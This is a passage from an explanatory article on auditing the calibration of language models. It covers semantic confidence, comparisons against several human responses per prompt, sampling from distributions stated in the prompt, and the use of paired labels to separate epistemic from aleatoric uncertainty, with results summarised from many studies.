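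For discrete outcomes, their method arranges the possibilities in a ring and compares each with its neighbour. Any arrangement is allowed, and here too the choice affects the test's power but not its validity. Every outcome must have a positive probability, which rules out distributions truncated by top-p sampling. In their experiments with discrete outcomes, the input was a single number and the outcome was one of the 720 rankings of six items, a much easier setting than prompts and a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

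## Testing whole responses: one correct answer or many acceptable ones

A next-token test runs on text that people wrote, but users mostly want to know whether the model's own complete answers are right. To test complete answers, an auditor has to decide which responses count as the same outcome. This is fairly easy when a question has one correct answer, but when many responses would be acceptable, it is often unclear what the model's distribution should match.

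### Semantic calibration

Suppose an auditor asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. The model answers "Canberra" four times, "The capital is Canberra" three times, "Sydney" twice and "It's Melbourne" once. Grouping the responses by meaning gives 70% Canberra, 20% Sydney and 10% Melbourne. Nakkiran and colleagues call the share of the largest group, here 70%, the semantic confidence. The dataset's reference answer is Canberra, so the most common answer is correct.

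A model is semantically calibrated if, among all questions where its confidence is 70%, its most common answer is correct 70% of the time, and the same holds at every other confidence level. This is the same check as Ebert's table of rain forecasts, with "the most common answer is correct" in place of rain.

Ten responses per question are too few, because the largest group's share tends to be too high in a small sample. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a 50% probability, and each is correct on half of such questions. With ten responses, the larger group holds 62% of them on average, so this calibrated model looks overconfident by 12 percentage points. With 50 responses, as Nakkiran and colleagues use, the larger group still averages 56%.

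The result also depends on the function that groups the responses. For full-sentence answers, Nakkiran and colleagues used a second language model to extract a short answer from each response. For factual questions, it also grouped short answers that meant the same thing, such as "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA". If it had kept those two apart, the confidence would have been too low. A function that put every response in one group would make any model perfectly calibrated, with 100% confidence and 100% accuracy. An auditor should therefore fix the function in advance and check some of its groupings by hand.

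When a question has only one correct answer, the true conditional distribution gives that answer a probability of 100%. A model that is 70% confident that Canberra is the capital of Australia is therefore wrong about that question, just as a 50% forecast of heads is wrong for a double-headed coin. Semantic calibration is a property of a pool of questions, so a model can have it without being calibrated on each input.

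### Results for base and post-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues tested open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. Some were base models, trained only to predict text, and others were post-trained, meaning trained further to follow instructions. The researchers used up to 10,000 questions from each of two mathematics datasets (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2) and two factual ones (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics questions, a chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. This gave more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style.

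| Model | Short answer or full sentence | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Nearly always well calibrated | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Often overconfident | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2 |

Among base models that answered directly, size had no clear effect on calibration. Even models with a billion parameters or fewer were well calibrated, because they were right less often but also less confident.

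Base models with chain of thought appear underconfident partly because confidence is defined as the share of responses that give the most common answer. On GSM8K, that answer was almost always correct, but often only a modest share of responses gave it. If 60% of responses give the most common answer and it is always right, a confidence of 60% is 40 points too low for that answer. For a user who asks once, 60% is exactly right, because a single response is correct 60% of the time.

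The type of post-training also affected calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained on example answers, and one trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The last was clearly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

Post-training sometimes improves calibration, at least by other measures. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on classifying users' requests. The tuned version was worse calibrated in five pairs and better in three, and for two Qwen models it had about half the base model's calibration error. The study used 500 examples and calculated confidence from the probabilities of the generated tokens, so its results are not directly comparable with those of Nakkiran and colleagues.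 Developers can also train for calibration directly. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes a method that rewards each response according to both its correctness and its agreement with the model's other responses. This training changes the distribution an auditor would use to measure confidence.

### Why training on text could calibrate answers

Base models do surprisingly well, given that their training never groups answers by meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues explain this through log loss, which base training minimises. For example, a model's most common answer might be correct only 60% of the time on questions where its confidence is 70%. Scaling down the probabilities of all the strings that express this answer, so that they total 60%, and scaling up the rest would reduce the average log loss by about 0.023 per question. The paper proves that a model is perfectly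 calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment, based only on the confidence, would reduce its loss.

The rest of the explanation is less certain. It assumes that training makes all such easy improvements. The model also has to adjust its answer token by token. To make Canberra less likely as its final answer, it must change the probabilities of its first token, so it must be able to predict at that point how likely it is to end up at Canberra. This is plausible for a question about a capital, but with a hard mathematics problem, the model may be unable to predict its answer until it has written out the reasoning. That would explain why chain of thought disrupts calibration.

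Nakkiran and colleagues tested this idea on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models and three answer styles. They trained small add-ons to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of a model's final answers. Where the add-on predicted well, the model was also well calibrated, and the failures were mostly with chain of thought. This check doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an auditor could run it on questions that nobody has answered. But it measures only whether the model can predict its own answers, and the evidence linking this to calibration is limited to 15 results from one model family on one dataset.

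The explanation does not cover training for rewards, which can favour overconfidence. Suppose the available information supports probabilities of 70% for Canberra and 30% for Sydney. Under log loss, a model does best by giving the answers those probabilities. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one nothing, always answering Canberra earns 0.7 points on average, while answering in proportion to the probabilities earns only 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A model that learns to maximise its reward will therefore have 100% confidence and 70% accuracy on such questions.

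*Express Your Doubts* (2025) also argues, in general terms, that a model asked for its best guess should generate that guess with a probability higher than the probability that it is correct. The model may still be able to state a calibrated probability when asked.

### What the top answer leaves out

Nakkiran and colleagues measure semantic calibration only for the model's most common answer. Suppose a model always gives its top three answers probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, but they are correct 70%, 5% and 25% of the time. It passes because the first probability is right, although its second and third answers are in the wrong order. An auditor could check the second answer in the same way. Checking the whole distribution is much harder because open-ended questions have a huge number of possible answers. Nakkiran and colleagues consider full calibration too strong to expect in general.

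As in other pooled tests, errors in different groups of questions, such as history and sports, can cancel out. The study's base models were calibrated on each of the four datasets separately, which is some evidence against large errors of this kind, but each dataset is broad enough that errors could still cancel out within it. Nakkiran and colleagues also say they would expect different behaviour on some datasets, such as TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

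### Several human responses to the same prompt

Suppose a dataset contains the prompt "Suggest a name for a black cat", with "Midnight" as its only reference response. If a model suggests Midnight 10% of the time, we can't tell from this reference whether that is too often or too rarely, or how the model should divide the other 90%. Many real requests also have several acceptable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), annotators judged how many reasonable answers open-ended queries allowed, and chose "fewer than 3" only 19% of the time.

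Some researchers have therefore used datasets with several human responses to each input. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) measured how much two people's responses to the same input differ in wording, grammar and meaning, and compared this with how much two responses from a model differ.

| Task | Inputs | Human responses per input | Variety of the model's responses |
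|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into German | 500 | 10 | Far too low |
| Simplifying a sentence | 2,000 | 10 | Too low |
| Writing a story | 759 | 5 to 92 | Somewhat too high |
| Continuing a conversation | 1,028 | 5 | Somewhat too high |

These were small models, such as GPT-2 for the stories, but the examples show errors that a single reference would hide. Ten translators rendered "reacted cautiously" in German in six different ways, while all ten of the model's translations used the same phrase. In one conversation where a speaker has to take a business call, all the people replied with some version of "go ahead", but the model mostly produced long statements, including "You need a friend".

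A model can match the variety of human responses and still give the wrong responses. If half of people suggest Midnight and half suggest Shadow, a model that suggests Snowy and Ginger equally often may have the same variety. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore also measured the distances between human and model responses, and compared them with the distances between the responses of two groups of people. By this measure, the models came fairly close to human responses for most tasks and sampling settings, though not as close as a second group of people did.

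Repeated responses are most useful when they are independent draws from one distribution, but in these datasets they sometimes are not. One prompt asked writers to set their stories in a shared fictional world, so the human stories resembled one another for a reason the model had no access to. In the conversation dataset, one annotator could write up to three responses to the same input and may have deliberately made them different.

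### Guessing the next word

Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Predict the Next Word*, used a simpler task with more responses. The Provo Corpus contains 55 short English passages. At each of 2,687 positions, about 40 people saw the text so far and guessed the next word. Ilia and Aziz measured the total variation distance between these guesses and words sampled from a model. This distance is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

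The distance is hard to interpret without a control, because small samples differ by chance. If two groups of 20 people each choose at random among the same 20 words, the average distance between the groups is about 0.51. Ilia and Aziz therefore split the participants at each position in half and measured the distance between the halves. They also calculated the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, using the word the author wrote as the correct answer.

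| Predictor | Average distance from people's guesses | Calibration error for the author's word |
|---|---|---|
| Other half of the participants | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| GPT-2 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| BLOOM | 0.61 | 0.07 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.76 | 0.45 |

Ilia and Aziz had to replace GPT-2's predictions with human guesses at about 60% of positions to bring its distances down to the human level. The model did worst where many words were plausible. Fine-tuning it on passages from the corpus did not help, and neither did counting words with similar meanings as the same word.

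GPT-2 has a much lower calibration error than the human participants, even though its distribution is further from their guesses. Ilia and Aziz conclude that the calibration error is unreliable when people disagree. It certainly shows little about the spread at any one position, since it pools the positions and uses only the top word. But the two columns also use different targets. GPT-2 learned to predict what authors write, not readers' best guesses at the next word. A model could match authors perfectly and still be far from readers, so the distance alone does not show that GPT-2 is a poor model of written text.

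In *Learning to vary*, Groot, Lacunes and Ilia (2025) tried to reduce the distance by training models on the participants' guesses. They trained on 80% of the passages and measured the distance on the rest.

| Training data | GPT-2 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.607 | 0.812 |
| Author's word at each position | 0.612 | 0.805 |
| Most common guess at each position | 0.556 | 0.563 |
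| All guesses at each position | 0.550 | 0.499 |
| Two halves of the participants, for comparison | 0.443 | 0.443 |

Training on all the guesses brought Mistral most of the way to the human level. However, training only on the most common guess produced about 80% of that improvement, so Mistral probably learned more about which words participants favour than about how much their guesses vary. The training also made Mistral less accurate on a small set of questions with one correct answer. The test set was small too, with only 11 passages, a fifth of the corpus.

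### Models that cover only part of the human range

More recent models' responses often vary too little, even in open-ended tasks. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) tested five open instruction-tuned models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on finding new uses for an object, naming words as unrelated as possible, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They represented each response by an embedding and counted a human response as covered if at least one model response was close to it. For comparison, they repeated this with an equal number of other human responses in place of the model responses.

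| Task | Covered by other people | Covered by a model, temperature 1.0 | Covered by a model, temperature 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for an object | 88.9% | 49.5% | 20.8% |
| Unrelated words | 89.4% | 55.2% | 22.0% |
| Fan fiction | 88.5% | 53.4% | 39.9% |

The percentages depend on what counts as close, but on average the models covered less than people did under every definition that Yang and colleagues tried. The models missed unusual responses most often. In the fan fiction, these included passages written in fragmentary prose and ones with characters from outside the Harry Potter books.

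At a temperature of 1.0, between 92% and 97% of the models' responses were close to some human response, slightly more than for the comparison group of people. An auditor who judged the responses one at a time would therefore miss the problem. Coverage can also miss problems, because it ignores how often each response occurs. A model could cover every human response while giving 95% of its probability to a single one.

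The models Giulianelli and colleagues used for stories and conversations had the opposite problem. These models weren't instruction-tuned, but they were also smaller and were tested on different tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison alone whether instruction tuning caused the difference.

### Choosing the reference population

Anyone testing a model against human responses has to decide whose responses count. Suppose a prompt asks for the name of the season after summer, and that British people always write "autumn" and Americans always write "fall". If 80% of the people who could have answered are American, the true conditional distribution gives "fall" a probability of 80%. With equal numbers from each country, the probability is 50%. A model that answers "fall" 80% of the time is therefore right for the first population but not the second. The prompt does not specify the population,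 so the auditor has to do so as part of the test.

Ilia and Aziz note that a tester could choose any population, such as the intended audience of an application. Giulianelli and colleagues add that variation within one person differs from variation across a population. One British person asked ten times would say "autumn" every time, even if a mixed group would split evenly.

The natural reference for a base model is text of the kind it was trained on. A post-trained model may have no natural reference, because its developers usually train it to give answers that users find helpful, not to give each answer as often as people do. For example, it might always reply "autumn, or fall in American English", which matches neither population but may be the best answer for a user whose country is unknown. Without a specified target, the model has no true conditional distribution to match, so the auditor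 can measure the variety of its answers but not its calibration.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that a lack of variety is a form of miscalibration. They cite a finding that one version of Mistral chose the name "Avery" 40 times as often as its frequency in the US population would suggest. This is clearly an error if the user wanted names typical of Americans. Avery may be a good answer for a novelist who needs one suitable name, but it would be a problem if every novelist received it. Hu and colleagues accept that the result depends on the choice of reference distribution. That choice is easiest when the model's purpose is to match people, as when it simulates survey respondents or users.

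Even when the auditor has fixed how responses are grouped by meaning, the share of responses in a group need not equal the probability of any real-world event. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* describes a model that assigns 60% to phrases meaning that a patient needs urgent review. After calibration on other cases, the probability that the patient's condition is urgent might be 51%.

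### Prompts that state their own distribution

Some prompts fully determine the target distribution. If a user asks for one random number from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, the correct probabilities follow from a formula: 1.8% for 0, 19.5% for 3, 19.5% for 4, and so on. An auditor can therefore check the model's whole distribution for this one prompt to any desired precision by drawing enough responses.

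With 1,000 independent responses, a perfect model would answer 4 about 195 times, give or take 25. Suppose a model answers 4 in 30% of its responses and keeps the other answers in the right proportions to each other. In a chi-square test with ten groups (one for each answer from 0 to 8, and one for 9 or more), its statistic would average about 78, far above the 5% threshold of 16.9.

Language models usually fail such tests badly. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports p-values close to zero for three simple distributions, although the models showed a good understanding of those distributions. The order of the options in the prompt also affected the answers. When a list of five game actions began with "up, down" instead of "left, right", models tended to choose "left" and "right". In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), models did worse on more complicated distributions.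 When prompts called for people's heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, the heights they generated had a standard deviation of only about 1 to 6 cm. The models did somewhat better when they generated many numbers in one response, where they could see and correct for their earlier choices.

In May 2026, Baldelli and colleagues examined whether training can correct this. They trained 12 models, most of them already instruction-tuned, on 24 families of distributions and tested them on 12 other families, including the Poisson distribution with a mean of 4.

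They used two training methods. One trains the model on numbers drawn from the stated distribution, and the other trains it directly on the correct probability of each next token. If each digit is a token, the first token for the Poisson example should be "1" with probability 8.1%, which is the combined probability of 1 and 10 through 19. If the first token is "1", the number should end there 90% of the time.

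Baldelli and colleagues measured the error as the Wasserstein distance between 1,000 responses and the stated distribution, divided by the width of that distribution's central 90% range. They then took the median error over the 12 new families.

| Model | Before training | Trained on token probabilities | Trained on sampled numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.313 | 0.237 | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.246 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
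| Gemma-3-27B | 0.241 | 0.104 | 0.120 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.635 | 0.149 | 0.112 |

The improvement is large, but the trained models are still far from correct. For a normal distribution, an error of 0.1 is equivalent to shifting every number by a third of a standard deviation. A perfect sampler would have an error of about 0.012 with 1,000 responses, so a formal test would still reject most of these distributions.

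The distance counts only responses that are valid numbers, so an auditor should also report the share of valid responses. Before training, 9.5% of Qwen3-0.6B's responses were valid. The distance is also sensitive to extreme values. When the Poisson mean was 1, a single response from the original GPT-OSS-20B was a number with more than 30 digits, which made the error for that prompt extremely large. Taking the median limits the effect of such cases.

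The trained models did better with their worst prompt wording than the original model did with its best. However, many models became worse at arithmetic reasoning, and the smaller ones often lost some general ability.

A model that passes such a test can follow a stated distribution, but its own forecasts may still be wrong. For example, it could draw perfectly from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4 when the correct mean for the number of storms next week is 7.

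It is also unclear how far the skill carries over to other tasks. Baldelli and colleagues asked models to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, so the target distribution was again known. After training on token probabilities, the total variation distance from an even spread fell from 0.284 to 0.184 for Qwen3-14B but rose from 0.066 to 0.187 for Llama-3.2-3B.

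They also asked for random cities, animals, foods and other items, 100 times per prompt. Gemma-3-27B's share of distinct answers rose from 6% to 40% after the same training. But a request for "a random city" does not specify whether every city should be equally likely or large cities should come up more often, so nobody can calculate how often the model should answer "Paris".

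## What two or more outcomes per input reveal

A second independent outcome for each input lets an auditor measure errors that one outcome per input can't reveal, however many inputs there are. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast. Suppose the model gives a large group of scans a probability of 50%, and doctors say "cast" for half of them. Every scan may be ambiguous, so that a randomly chosen doctor is equally likely to say yes or no. Or half of the scans may clearly call for a cast and the other half clearly not, and the model can't tell them apart.

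With one label per scan, the data look the same whether the scans are ambiguous or clear, as with the fair and fixed coins. If two doctors label each scan independently, about half of the pairs disagree when the scans are ambiguous, and none do when the scans are clear. Ten scans are almost always enough to tell the difference, because if the scans were ambiguous, all ten pairs would agree only about once in a thousand times.

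Uncertainty is aleatoric if it would remain for a forecaster who knew the true conditional distribution, and epistemic if that knowledge would remove it. The uncertainty in the model's 50% prediction is purely aleatoric if the scans are ambiguous and purely epistemic if they are clear.

### Measuring the distance to the truth

Let p be the true probability of "yes" for some input, q the model's prediction, and y₁ and y₂ two independent outcomes, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so

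average of (q − y₁)(q − y₂) = (q − p)²

With a single outcome, the auditor can only square the one error:

average of (q − y)² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The extra term is the randomness of the outcome. As with log loss, one outcome per input gives only the sum of the two terms.

For a 50% prediction, the product is 0.25 when the labels agree and −0.25 when they disagree.

| Scans given 50% | Average squared error, one label | Average product, two labels |
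|---|---|---|
| All ambiguous | 0.25 | 0 |
| Half ambiguous, half clear | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| All clear | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Averaging the product over many inputs gives an unbiased estimate of the model's average squared distance from the truth. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2021) derives an estimator for any number of labels per input, which reduces to this product when there are two. The paper warns against comparing each prediction with the share of yes labels, because that share is noisy. With two labels per input and true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, this comparison would give even a perfect model an average squared distance of 0.083.

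The product always lies between −0.25 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, 1,153 pairs are enough to estimate the average squared distance to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This estimate is coarse, because a model that is wrong by 22 percentage points at every input has an average squared distance of just under 0.05. Reducing the margin to 0.01 takes 25 times as many pairs, or about 29,000. The auditor needs a second outcome only for a random sample of this size, not for the whole dataset.

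### Why the impossibility result no longer applies

The proof that single-draw data cannot certify input-level calibration replaces each input's true distribution with one fixed outcome. If we observed two outcomes per input, the two would always match under this replacement, making it detectable.

For yes-or-no outcomes, an average squared distance of zero means that the prediction is right at almost every input, so pairs can show that a model is close to input-level calibration. But the estimate is an average over inputs. A value of 0.01 could mean that every prediction is off by 10 percentage points, or that 99% of predictions are exactly right and the other 1% are off by 100 points. At most 4% of predictions can be off by 50 points or more, but the average doesn't show which ones. One pair reveals little about its own input, since even a scan for which both labels are equally likely produces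 matching labels half the time.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) uses the same product to construct confidence intervals for the true probabilities. In the simplest version, if the average squared distance between prediction and true probability is at most D, then at least 90% of inputs have a true probability within √(D/0.1) of the prediction. For D = 0.001, that is within 0.1, so the intervals are 0.2 wide. If a model gives 50% to coins that really are fair, establishing this bound takes about 375,000 pairs of tosses by Hoeffding's inequality. For single tosses, Barber's lower bound on the average width is 0.9.

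Johnson and colleagues also let the width of the intervals vary. Their method divides each product by the model's estimate of its squared error at that input, so the intervals are narrower where the estimate is small. If these estimates are poor, the intervals are wider overall but still valid.

### Numerical outcomes and text

*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to numerical outcomes. Among inputs that a model treats alike, the covariance between two outcomes for the same input equals the variance of the inputs' true means. For example, the constant forecaster predicts N(0, 2) every day because it ignores m, today's information about tomorrow's temperature. If an auditor could run each day twice from the same m, the two temperatures would have a covariance of 1. Half of the forecast's variance of 2 therefore comes from ignoring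 m.

Covariance misses errors that affect only the spread. If the true distributions all have the same mean but some are wide and others narrow, the covariance is zero, even if the model gives them all the same forecast. An auditor can detect these errors by computing the yes-or-no product at every temperature t, with "the outcome is at or below t" as the event. Adding up the results over all t gives the part of the expected CRPS that comes from errors in the forecast. For the constant forecaster, this part is about 0.23 of the 0.80 degrees of expected CRPS. To get this figure from single outcomes, the auditor would also need the ideal forecaster for comparison.

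For responses in text, the auditor first sorts them into classes of equivalent answers. If the model gives class c a probability of q(c), and two people's responses fall in classes y₁ and y₂, the quantity to average is

Σ q(c)² − q(y₁) − q(y₂) + 1 if y₁ = y₂ (0 otherwise)

Its average is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the true ones. For the model that suggests Snowy and Ginger for a black cat when people suggest Midnight and Shadow, the average is 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0.5 = 1. A correct model would average 0. An auditor who can only sample from the model can estimate each q(c) from the model's responses, and the sum of their squares from how often two responses match.

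### Second-order calibration

The product measures how wrong a model is on average. A more useful model would also indicate where it is likely to be wrong. Johnson and colleagues consider models that report a variance v along with each probability q. Such a model is second-order calibrated if, among all inputs with the same report, the true probabilities have mean q and variance v. For the X-rays, a second-order calibrated model should report q = 0.5 in both situations, but v = 0 for the ambiguous scans and v = 0.25 for the clear ones. With more than two outcomes, a covariance matrix replaces v.

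Johnson and colleagues prove that second-order calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration at predicting pairs of outcomes. A developer can therefore train a model on pairs with log loss, as for any other prediction, and obtain the variance from

v = P(yes) × [P(second is yes, given that the first is yes) − P(yes)]

For the clear scans, seeing one "cast" label makes a second one certain, so v = 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. For the ambiguous scans, the first label doesn't help predict the second, so v = 0. The paper's title compares this to cheating on an exam. Looking at someone else's answer helps only a student who doesn't already know it, so an expert has no reason to cheat.

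The training needs two real outcomes for each input. Foglia and colleagues prove that if a developer uses one outcome twice, the model learns only its total uncertainty, without separating the two kinds.

#### Ambiguous images

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, such as trucks and deer, each labelled by at least 50 people. They used half the images for training and validation and the other half for testing, and treated the share of people who chose each category as its true probability. The table compares each method's predicted variance with its actual average squared error, summed over the categories. In the harder version, they added more categories and scrambled the middle of each picture.

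| Method | Predicted | Actual | Predicted, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, distance-aware network | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Ensemble of eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Treating all uncertainty as epistemic | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from how much several separately trained networks disagree. Its estimate was the same in both versions, although its actual error nearly tripled. Networks trained in the same way can share a mistake, which their disagreement doesn't measure. The other methods in the table had the same labels to learn from, so the improvement came from how the model used those labels.

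#### Statements about the digits of π

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on text by training a small language model (19 million parameters) to respond to requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π". The correct responses were true statements about the digit, chosen at random, such as "That's an even number". The model saw early digits more often than later ones, so it learned only some of them.

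The probability of one exact sentence is low even when the model has learned the digit, because there are many ways to describe it. The researchers therefore divided a statement's probability by its probability after the model was shown the same statement as someone else's answer. For digit 236, which the model had learned is 8, the ratio for "That's eight" was about 1. For digit 2506, which it had not learned, showing it "Sure, that's six" raised the probability of the same sentence from 0.8% to 3.2%, a ratio of 0.25. "That's an even number" had a ratio of 0.53, which makes sense because a guess about evenness is right about half the time.

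If the model is calibrated on pairs, one minus the average ratio is an upper limit on the share of false statements. Johnson and colleagues checked this on 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits, and the actual share was usually slightly below the limit. Selecting statements by this ratio worked at least as well as selecting them by probability or by agreement between samples. But some malformed statements had ratios in the thousands, which is impossible for a calibrated model. The researchers recommend rejecting any statement whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

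#### Paths across a frozen lake

In the last experiment, a model with 85 million parameters learned to imitate experts who walk across a grid to a goal. A shortcut crosses a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always know where the patch is, but the model's input shows it only half the time. Both demonstrations in a training pair avoid the same patch, so when the patch is hidden, one expert's path is evidence about which paths are safe for the other.

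Ordinary imitation would lead the model to cross at random when it can't see the patch. Johnson and colleagues instead allowed only paths whose ratio was within 0.05 of 1. In the examples they show, the model took the shortcut when the patch was visible and walked around the lake when the patch was hidden. They present this as a proof of concept and do not report how often the method fails.

### Checking the reported variance

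To check second-order calibration, an auditor has to group inputs by the reported probability and variance, but exact values rarely repeat. Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026) show in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* that, without further restrictions, an estimate of the calibration error may not improve no matter how many pairs the auditor collects. They therefore add a little random noise to the model's reports, both during the test and when the model is used. The error of the estimate then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs.

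Ciosek and colleagues also used pairs to correct a model's reports. In one test, they looked for items on which two new crowd workers would disagree, in a set of 300 items with 20 votes each. When they corrected both the probability and the variance, they found 46.4 disagreements per 100 items checked, compared with 30.9 when they corrected only the probability and 49.8 with a method that used the true vote shares. They constructed the model's reports so that neither the probability nor the variance alone could separate ambiguous items from clear ones, so the gain may be smaller for an ordinary model.

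Hoarau (2026), in *Can We Trust Our Models?*, proposes a test called epistemic calibration that needs only one label per input. It applies to models, such as ensembles, that give a distribution of probabilities for each input. A model passes if, among inputs with the same distribution, the frequency of yes equals the distribution's mean. Hoarau shows that the distribution's variance then equals the average squared gap between the ensemble members' predictions and that frequency.

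This condition is stronger than ordinary calibration of the mean, but it can't distinguish the two X-ray situations. An ensemble whose members all predict 50% passes whether the scans are ambiguous or clear. An ensemble in which half the members predict 0% and half predict 100% also passes in both situations, even though it reports a variance of 0.25 instead of 0. The test only compares the mean prediction with the frequency of yes, and both are 50% in all these cases. Passing therefore doesn't show that the reported variance matches the real variation among inputs.

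### More than two outcomes

Pairs of outcomes determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities within a group of inputs, but not their full distribution. Suppose half the scans in one group have a true probability of 30% and half have 70%. In a second group, 84% of scans have a true probability of 50%, 8% have 0% and 8% have 100%. Both groups have a mean of 50% and a variance of 0.04, so pairs of labels disagree 42% of the time in both. Three labels per scan don't distinguish the groups either. With four labels per scan, all four agree for 24.8% of scans in the first group and 26.5% in the second.

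Ahdritz and colleagues call k independent labels for one input a k-snapshot. A model is higher-order calibrated if it predicts the whole distribution of true probabilities among the inputs it treats alike. Datasets don't contain these probabilities, but the share of each label in a snapshot approximates its probability, and the approximation improves with k. If a model predicts the distribution of snapshots correctly, its error on the distribution of true probabilities is at most ℓ/(2√k), where ℓ is the number of possible labels. This error is the sum of the absolute differences in probability across labels, averaged after matching the predicted distributions to the true ones as closely as possible. For yes-or-no labels, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.1, or 5 percentage points in the probability of yes, takes 100 labels per input.

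The number of inputs needed also grows, because the auditor has to estimate how often each snapshot occurs. There are at most ℓᵏ possible snapshots, and fewer when the order of the labels doesn't matter. The table applies the paper's bound on the number of inputs needed to estimate the distribution of snapshots in one group of inputs to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

| Possible labels | Labels per input | Possible snapshots | Inputs that are enough |
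|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1,015 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 2,124 |
| 10 | 2 | 55 | 8,224 |
| 10 | 10 | 92,378 | 12.8 million |

Two labels per input are enough for many purposes. One common measure of aleatoric uncertainty for yes-or-no outcomes is 4p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. It is 1 for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Two independent labels for the same input disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so doubling the rate of disagreement across inputs estimates the average of this measure. Shannon entropy, the other usual measure, takes more labels to estimate accurately.

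Ahdritz and colleagues also used CIFAR-10H, where their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty kept improving as snapshots grew well beyond k = 2. The images with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in tight close-ups, but people still recognised them easily. More training data could improve the model on such images. Images with mostly aleatoric uncertainty tended to be of poor quality, and people disagreed about them too.

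### Language models

Most work on uncertainty in language models doesn't use repeated outcomes. According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), most methods are heuristics for detecting wrong answers, and few explicitly separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that such methods work best when a question is clear and has one correct answer. When several answers were correct, the methods gave correct responses higher uncertainty scores, making them harder to distinguish from wrong ones. When a question was ambiguous, models usually picked one interpretation and answered with apparent confidence.

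*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) uses a larger model in place of repeated outcomes. If a small model's next-token prediction is uncertain but a large model's is confident, the method classifies the small model's uncertainty as epistemic. If both predictions are uncertain, it treats the uncertainty as approximately aleatoric, although the large model may also lack the relevant knowledge. An auditor can't use the method on the most capable model available, because there is no better model to compare it with.

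Repeated outcomes are easy to collect when a small model learns to imitate a large one, because the developer can sample the large model as often as necessary. Ahdritz and colleagues mention this setting as a natural use of snapshots. Tests on these samples would measure how closely the small model matches the large one, but not whether either matches what people write.

### Independent draws

All these methods assume that the outcomes for an input are independent draws from its true distribution. If they are not independent, the average product becomes (q − p)² plus the covariance between the two labels for that input. If the second doctor sees the first doctor's answer and always repeats it, ambiguous scans look like clear ones, and a perfect model appears to have an average squared distance of 0.25. Even a correlation of 0.2 between the doctors' answers would add 0.05 to the average product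 for ambiguous scans.

Using the same two doctors for every scan causes the opposite error if they follow different policies. Suppose one says "cast" for 80% of ambiguous scans and the other for 20%, each deciding independently. The average probability is 50%, so a model that predicts 80% is off by 30 percentage points. But the average product is (0.8 − 0.8) × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0, so the model appears perfect. For a model that correctly predicts 50%, the average would be −0.09. A squared distance can't be negative, so a clearly negative average suggests that the labels are not independent draws. The auditor can avoid this by choosing two doctors at random from a large pool for each scan.

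Even independent labels record only the annotators' judgments, which can be wrong. Suppose doctors wrongly report a fracture in 5% of healthy bones and miss 20% of real fractures. In a group of scans where 60% of the bones are broken, they report a fracture 50% of the time, so a model that correctly predicts 60% looks overconfident. Adding more doctors with the same error rates leaves the average at 50%. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that, in general, neither averaging the labels nor taking a majority vote removes this kind of bias.

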